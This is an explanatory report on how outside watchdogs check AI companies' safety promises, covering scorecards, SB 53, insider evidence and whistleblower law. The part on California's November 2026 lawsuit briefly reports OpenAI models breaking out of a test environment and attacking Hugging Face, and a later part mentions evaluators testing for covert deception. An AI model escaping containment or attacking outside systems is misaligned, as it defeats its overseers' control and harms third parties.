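# How outside AI safety watchdogs get their information, and how legal pressure affects what they publish

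## Who checks AI companies' safety promises, and what they check

AI safety watchdogs are organisations outside the AI companies and government that check whether the companies keep their public safety promises, and publish what they find. They watch frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most watchdogs are small, and one of the better-known ones was a single person with a website. None can force a company to answer questions. Until January 2026, no American state had a law written specifically for the promises the watchdogs were checking.

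### What the companies have promised

A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer about how it will test, secure or restrict its models. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the first broad set of voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model), and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. More companies signed later. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, cites an August 2025 study of 16 companies that put average compliance at 53% and OpenAI's at 83%. These figures are second-hand, and they depend heavily on how the scorer interprets loosely worded promises.

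The British and South Korean governments announced more exact commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would "in the extreme" neither develop nor deploy the model.

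The signatories also agreed to explain what role, if any, outsiders, including civil society, play in checking whether the companies follow their frameworks. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risks, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text does not specify who decides when this exception applies.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. For example, a company might commit to putting certain protections in place before releasing a model if tests show that it could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

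Developers publish a system card (some companies say model card) with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders read it for signs that the company followed its framework. Under the voluntary regime, developers sometimes released models without one. The EA Crux Project lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released without a model card, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released without a technical safety report.

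California then gave these documents legal force with SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025) and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, either separately or in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable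 and made in good faith.

The requirement that companies comply with their own safety frameworks is new. A company that ignored its framework in 2025 risked embarrassment, but since January 2026 it has risked a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the full act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, but each company chooses its own thresholds. A company may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they came near certain danger levels. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit, in which a body given unpublished information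 checks the company's claims. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment and report how far outside evaluators took part, but one that used none could presumably just say so.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so an outside group that believes it has found a breach has to take its case to him. Some of the most telling information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The act exempts these incident reports and risk summaries, along with employees' reports of danger, from California's public records law. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify what they cut.

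In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

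### The watchdogs

It is easiest to sort watchdogs by what they produce, although several produce more than one thing.

**Document trackers** collect what the companies publish and note what is missing. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) lists company safety frameworks on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of about early 2025, eleven companies had published a framework and seven Seoul signatories had not. IBM and Samsung had published documents that fell short of a framework for severe risks. METR says that it does not necessarily endorse the documents it lists.

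A list like this is modest work, but it turns a vague promise into a yes-or-no check of whether a company did what it promised by a set date. The seven included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework, more than a year after the deadline they had accepted.

Zach Stein-Perlman founded AI Lab Watch and ran it alone. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He gathered public information on what each company was doing about safety and scored the company against a list of what he thought it should do. He had reservations about the scores, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, leaving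 open whether he would return or hand it to someone else. Its grades are therefore more than a year old, and in that time the companies have rewritten their frameworks and SB 53 has come into force.

**Scorecards** rate several companies against one fixed list of criteria. The most prominent is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts, all volunteers, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to the institute's summary. The reviewers worked mainly from public material, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

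The Future of Life Institute calls its index impartial, but Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation. Readers should know that the graders have a position on AI risk, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. The institute is still active, and its home page listed the summer index among its recent projects in early December 2026.

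SaferAI, a French nonprofit, began publishing ratings of companies' risk management in 2024. Academics run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed their indicators and added new companies in between, which may explain part of the fall.

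**Technical evaluators** run experiments on the models themselves or examine a company's own tests. METR does this as well as keeping its list. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce, a research lab, studies how AI systems behave and how well companies' tests capture that behaviour. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named all three, along with Goodfire, a firm that analyses the inner workings of models, as assessors who would work with its internal systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

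Goodfire is the least like a watchdog. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

Critics doubt evaluators' independence because of the companies' control over their work and because of personal ties. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may see and whom they may talk to. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan commentary on METR's eight-week investigation at Anthropic, emphasizes METR's links to the effective altruism movement and its origins in the Alignment Research Center, whose head had once worked with Anthropic's chief executive. The Blaze doesn't identify any finding that METR distorted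 or withheld. Still, the AI safety field is small, and skilled evaluators will often know the people they are evaluating.

**Groups that file complaints** take their findings to someone with power over the company, such as an attorney general, or to the press. The Midas Project is one example, and it also monitors company policies. It calls itself a watchdog nonprofit and refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, which leaves it with few obvious backers. In an early funding appeal on Manifund, *The Midas Project*, its founder wrote that small individual donations were particularly important. He had campaign experience from the animal movement, and he acknowledged that the group's first AI campaign had a weak record and that its methods might turn AI company staff against safety concerns. The group still appears to be active. In *Guess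 Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, a video maker, Woodhouse, introduces the first of the YouTube videos he now makes for it.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, leans further towards campaigning. It launched in June 2025 and bought a six-figure advertising campaign that month, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*.

### Where their information comes from

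Watchdogs get their information from three sources. The first is public documents, such as the frameworks and system cards that companies publish by choice or because SB 53 requires it. The second is current and former employees, who describe what happened inside a company or share its documents, sometimes at risk to their careers. The third is access that a developer grants to chosen outsiders, who can examine unreleased models or internal records, or talk to staff, on terms both sides agree to.

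### The legal terms

Companies can also get information from watchdogs, and in the United States they usually do so through a lawsuit. If a company is in court against a rival, for example, the case goes through discovery, the stage in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders. The company's lawyers can then serve a watchdog with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The watchdog has to respond even though it is a non-party, meaning it is neither suing nor being sued in the case.

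A non-party that finds the demand improper or too broad can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. That usually takes a lawyer, and the fees might be a burden for a group with a handful of staff, though not for a large company.

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear legal or financial consequences. The term appears in SB 53. When an employee asks for an emergency order against retaliation, the law requires the judge to consider the chilling effect on colleagues who might otherwise speak up. The effect is hard to measure because there is no published record of what people withheld.

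A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit meant more to burden a critic than to win. The term does not quite fit a subpoena to a non-party, who is not being sued. But responding to a demand for documents can still take up a small organisation's time and money, and may expose its private correspondence.

### Two disputes

People who follow this field disagree about how much a watchdog needs to see. Some think published documents are enough to catch a company breaking its word, and that a watchdog is more trustworthy if it doesn't need anyone's permission. Others answer that companies write these documents themselves, so only insiders, or outsiders with real access to the company, will reveal the failures that matter.

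The second dispute began in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Some saw the subpoenas as ordinary litigation, in which a company may seek evidence from anyone who holds it, while others saw them as a way to silence critics who could not afford to fight back.

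## The case for judging companies on public documents

Some watchdogs use only public documents. This has drawbacks, but defenders of the approach see several advantages. A reader who doubts a finding can check it in the same system card. The company cannot withdraw access if it dislikes the result, because it never gave any, and no employee has to risk a job to supply evidence. The watchdog can also report when a company has published nothing about a promise it made in public.

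The most disputed part of the method is how it treats a company's silence. The fullest defence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 53% average compliance figure. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies using only material that the companies had published themselves, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They admit that only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company may have kept a promise without leaving any public trace. But they think public disclosure is a fair basis for judging the companies, which made their promises in public and say they support transparency. This approach also gives each company control over its own score, since it decides what to publish.

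### From a promise to a score

An assessor first has to collect the promises word for word, because the wording is often the problem. The White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining what would count, so the assessor has to turn that phrase into a test. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 pieces, each copied verbatim from the text, and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each. A company passed on trust and safety if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority over risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

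Yes-or-no tests are easy to repeat, but they miss differences in quality. In its early 2025 framework, Meta promised protections against theft only as far as they were technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta gets full credit on a test of whether it has a framework. A grader who scores the framework's content can take off points for that phrase, though two graders may disagree about how many.

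The assessor then searches for evidence. Wang and colleagues read blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed, and checked the links by hand. Even a careful search misses information, so a company that seems not to have disclosed something may just have a badly organised website. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent's search with the researchers' own for six companies. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, but missed information the researchers had found for 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its work.

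Companies also take pages down, so a careful assessor saves a dated copy of every page. The copies let the assessor compare old and new versions of a policy, and they protect the assessor if a company later denies having published something.

Usually, two people score separately and then settle their differences. Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their 480 judgements before any discussion. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about half the final scores were passes, and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed around half the time. The scorers for the Transparency Index agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the index team writes its own indicators and can make them precise, while Wang and colleagues had to work with the White House's wording.

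Before publishing, the assessor should invite the company to correct its score. The Transparency Index team sent every company its provisional results. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, to 40.69. Some of that rise came from companies disclosing more, not from fixing the scorers' mistakes. Still, without this step, an index's scores are probably too low.

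The last step is to publish the scores, preferably with the evidence behind each one. Wang and colleagues released a justification for all 480 of their judgements, along with references to the public material they used, so any reader can catch their errors without inside access. For example, the average score for securing model weights is 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results section. The figures differ because the abstract counts the data company Palantir as scoring zero, while their table of scores gives it full marks.

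### How to count silence

Suppose a watchdog tests two invented companies against ten criteria. Company A meets six, fails two and has published nothing about the other two. Company B meets three and has published nothing about the other seven.

| | Company A (invented) | Company B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 6 | 3 |
| Criteria failed | 2 | 0 |
| No public information | 2 | 7 |
| Score if silence counts as failure | 60% | 30% |
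| Score if silence is left out | 75% | 100% |
| Possible range of actual compliance | 60–80% | 30–100% |

Company A scores 6 out of 10, or 60%, if the watchdog counts silence as failure, and 6 out of 8, or 75%, if it leaves out the two criteria on which the company is silent. Most raters count silence as failure because otherwise a company could score higher by publishing less. Company B, which published very little, would get a perfect score and rank ahead of A if silence were left out.

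But the 60% is only the share of criteria that Company A has publicly shown it meets. If A also meets the two criteria it is silent on, its actual compliance is 80%. A watchdog can prevent most misreadings by publishing the three counts separately, so that readers can see which criteria A failed and which it hasn't documented.

Criteria that don't apply to a company cause a similar problem. Four of Wang and colleagues' 30 criteria concern watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated images and audio. Anthropic made no models that produce either, and the researchers gave it all four points by default. It scored 24 out of 30, or 80%, but would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, without those criteria. The effect on Anthropic is small, but the default points help explain why watermarking was the best-kept commitment in the study, at 92.2%. The average among the eight companies that made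 such models was 83.9%.

### What the White House study found

The 16 companies were the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues counted evidence published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

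Securing model weights was the weakest area. At least ten companies scored zero on it, and Palantir may be an eleventh. Companies have a decent excuse for silence here, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that at least one company met each of the three security criteria, so some disclosure must be possible.

Companies have less excuse for the next weakest result. They averaged 34.4% on third-party reporting, which covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, and eight scored zero. A company that runs a reward scheme wants people to know about it, so if nobody can find the scheme, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't cover AI. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence about some promises than others, although the study scores it as zero either way.

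Companies did little better on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The average was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly shown that they tested for every kind of risk named in the commitment.

The study therefore supports only the claim that, by the end of 2024, the companies had publicly demonstrated about half of what they had promised the White House. It doesn't establish that they broke the rest of their promises. The evidence is also almost two years old now.

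### Other scorecards

Days after the deadline for the Seoul commitments, The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories on their safety frameworks. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitments. The group also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, mentions the tracker.

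METR lists Meta and xAI among the companies that had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft. This is consistent with The Midas Project's findings, because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project asked whether it contained everything the company had promised. A company can therefore accurately cite METR's result in its own defence even while a critic accurately cites The Midas Project's.

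The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven reviewers, who graded each company in six domains. It also sent companies a questionnaire about matters they rarely publish, such as protection for whistleblowers and tests by outside evaluators. Some companies did not answer, so the reviewers had less information about them.

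The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary lists overall scores from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The companies did best on information sharing, where Anthropic earned a B+. They did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. No company got above a D+ in that category, and six of the nine failed.

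The reviewers decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. An outsider can check OpenAI's 25 passes out of 30 in the White House study by counting them again, but cannot fully reconstruct its C in the AI Safety Index. Using public evidence loses some of its advantage if outsiders can't see how the evidence led to the grade.

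The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model was trained on some of the answers.

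The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues carried over only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, and 55 are completely new. They also made some tests stricter because earlier editions had given points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. Even so, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2 under the same new rules, which suggests that something changed at Meta and Mistral too. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because the company stopped writing its own report for the index.

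Other groups, such as SaferAI with risk management, have applied the same approach to narrower subjects. The nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 providers document the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

### Catching a promise that changes

A company can keep every promise in its current policy after dropping an important one from the previous version. A watchdog will notice this only if it has kept the old text.

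Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest recent example. It contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might reasonably think that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Comparing the versions shows what the company promised and when it dropped the promise, though it can't settle whether that reasoning is right.

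The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Yet Anthropic's overall grade remained a C+, as in the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the best in that domain. The institute also credited the company with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, so the reviewers may have felt that these strengths made up for the change. A reader who looked only at the grades would not have known that Anthropic had withdrawn one of its best-known promises.

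The institute also asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments." Google had given some warning in its February 2025 framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A tracker that records such conditions when they first appear lets readers know early that a promise may not hold.

Companies also stop disclosing information without announcing it. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported to the Transparency Index the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three. AI21 still had one of the highest scores that year, so again the overall score would not have revealed the change.

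Software can do much of the comparing. Open Terms Archive, a project that saves successive versions of online services' terms, checks 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech* (Naidu, 2026) used the project's records to compare policies through 2025 and found that large technology companies were collecting more data to train AI, including people's exchanges with AI products. Those are data policies rather than safety frameworks, but the technique is the same. The Midas Project's Watchtower site applies it to AI companies' policies. The comparison is limited to versions that someone saved, and Open Terms Archive began its AI collection only in November 2025. A person also still has to read the changes, because software can't distinguish a corrected typo from a deleted safeguard.

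### Objections

Critics say scorecards reward paperwork, because a company with a good legal and communications department can publish an impressive policy and ignore it. The scorecards provide some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a helpful step even where other conduct contradicted it. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company.

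Defenders reply that a scorecard isn't meant to certify that a model is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the same point to business readers who might use the grades as a buying guide. Published policies are also useful because employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to them. This defense seems right, but it requires giving up the idea that a high score shows good conduct, which public documents alone can rarely establish. An audit could provide better evidence of conduct, but the company would have to give the auditor access.

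A low score is more informative than a high one. A company that promised to publish a safety framework and hasn't published one has failed to do something easy, even if it behaves well in private.

Another complaint is that the criteria reflect the views of whoever wrote them. AI Lab Watch scored companies against its founder's own list of what they should be doing, so a company that disagreed with his list would lose points. The choice of questions can also reverse the order of companies in a ranking. OpenAI came first in the White House study, but in the Transparency Index it was in the middle group, which averaged 36. IBM scored 95 on transparency but 53% on the White House commitments.

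A watchdog that judges a company by the company's own promises largely avoids the complaint that it is imposing outside values. But this approach is lenient on companies that promised little, and it leaves out risks that nobody thought of in 2023. Raters who write their own criteria can cover those risks, and they should publish enough detail for readers to apply different weights.

The AI Safety Index allows a rough version of this. The institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI, but a reader who shares their view can leave out the existential safety grades and average the other five letter grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still take the top four places in that order. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral still come last, and Mistral still gets a failing grade. Only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places.

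Companies have the most reason to care about the objection that judging them on public documents punishes openness. A company that publishes a 200-page system card gives critics far more to fault than one that publishes nothing, which they can criticize only for its silence. Scorers can mostly fix this within a scorecard by counting silence as failure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the scorers did considerably better.

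Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 30% of the companies its team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said this sort of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to businesses. The paper suggests that the biggest developers may want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little to gain from reaching the top.

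Companies may also consider how their disclosures will be used outside the scorecard. Journalists and lawyers don't give them credit for candour, and The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drew on documents that OpenAI had published itself. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a cautious company can respond by publishing less. SB 53 limits this response by requiring large developers to publish certain documents, but they can still write those documents with their critics in mind.

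## The case for relying on insiders and leaked or court-released documents

A company is unlikely to admit in a system card that it skipped a safety test, or to publish an account of executives overruling safety staff or misleading the board. People who favour inside sources think these facts matter most, and that a watchdog can get them only from employees, leaked papers or documents released in court.

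Supporters' best example is a test that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, ran in India in 2022. Microsoft put the unreleased GPT-4 into its Bing search engine there before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release, had approved it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft reversed its denial after a former employee's account, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s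 lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

In June 2024, a watchdog that used only the companies' statements would have had nothing but Microsoft's denial. But Campbell also testified that the model didn't present a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. The insiders had usefully exposed a failure to follow a safety procedure, but not a dangerous release.

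### How The OpenAI Files was built

*The OpenAI Files* is the best-known attempt by watchdogs to assemble this kind of evidence. The Midas Project published the report in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit critical of large technology companies. Its roughly 50 pages cover OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, and Altman's integrity.

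Most of the evidence appears to have been public already. The two groups drew on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, and *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) noted that news outlets had already reported much of it. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), counts more than 200 sources, "including testimonies from dozens of ex-employees," which could be misread as dozens of new interviews. The publishers describe the report as a collection of "publicly documented" concerns, and the former employees quoted on its home page had all appeared in the press or on social media first.

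*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that the groups' source material also included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. The home page doesn't attribute any quotation to these conversations. They may have helped the groups decide which public claims to trust, though an outsider can't tell how much they shaped the report. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, said in an interview reported by Landymore that OpenAI's subpoena asked for every former employee the group had spoken to.

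For each of these quotations, the home page gives the speaker's name and former job, the date, the publication and a link. This works well for Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", because readers can open the post and see his own words.

It works less well for Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The report quotes her as saying she wasn't comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work). The entry is dated May 2025 and credits The Atlantic. According to the article, Murati said this to staff in 2023, so the entry gives the article's date, and readers are relying on the magazine's account of a private remark.

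The report also cites a Washington Post article in which unnamed senior employees accused Altman of psychological abuse. A reader can confirm that the Post published this, but can't check who said it. Counting articles doesn't help much either, because several about the same dispute may rely on the same few people.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Most employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, which are meant to stop departing researchers from taking valuable methods to a competitor. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except where the law gives them a right to, and argues that its technology matters for national security. It is hard for an insider to judge whether describing a rushed safety test would reveal a trade secret, and they could be sued if they guess wrong.

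Employees may also have much of their wealth in company shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so even a vague threat to those shares can be effective.

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than confidentiality, because it can forbid criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company. According to the passage Willison (2024) reproduced, they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

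Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed some of the harshest language and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers claimed staff had to waive their right to federal whistleblower payments.

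Anthropic, like OpenAI and Meta, had such agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company was free to say so, and that it would not enforce these agreements against people who raised safety concerns. This promise is useful, but it doesn't clearly cover criticism of Anthropic's business conduct or its leaders.

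Current employees can lose their jobs as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him after he sent the board a memo about weak security. By his account, which Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI gave leaking as the reason but told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. This is his side of the dispute, and OpenAI had not responded to it when Zvi wrote.

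OpenAI's written rules now forbid this kind of retaliation. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all personnel, covers concerns about the safety of its technology, and allows anonymous reports.

These restrictions make it hard to know why insiders stay silent. The insiders' letter of June 2024 contained few specific allegations. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more, but they may instead have had little to add.

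### Whom the law protects

Several former OpenAI employees signed that letter, which The Verge covered in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the AI risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. SB 53 partly addresses this complaint, but neither it nor the pending federal bill protects people who report concerns to a watchdog.

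| | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom | Journalist or watchdog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, violations | All employees under California law | Violations of SB 53 | Public authorities or certain people inside the company | No |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Covered employees" only | Specific and substantial dangers, even if legal | California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | No |
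| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former AI employees | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | Federal government | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities | Yes, under certain conditions |

California law protects all employees who report violations of SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

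LawAI finds SB 53's definition of a covered employee ambiguous. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who comes across the same danger while working on something else may not. Early drafts of the bill protected a much wider range of workers, including contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In the opinion piece *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch call the protections inadequate as written but think the state could fix much of this by interpreting the law generously.

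In the text that Counsel Stack (2025) publishes, SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include the public, although Tech Policy Press described the law as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". SB 53 would protect a safety tester who told the Attorney General that her company ignored its framework, but not if she told The Midas Project.

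A memo like Aschenbrenner's might qualify today, since a board presumably has authority over the company's employees. But its author would still have to show either that the memo concerned a violation of SB 53, or that he was a covered employee and the security weakness created a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to complain inside the company. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Internal complaints may get problems fixed, but they don't directly inform watchdogs, who also can't see the reports employees make to the state.

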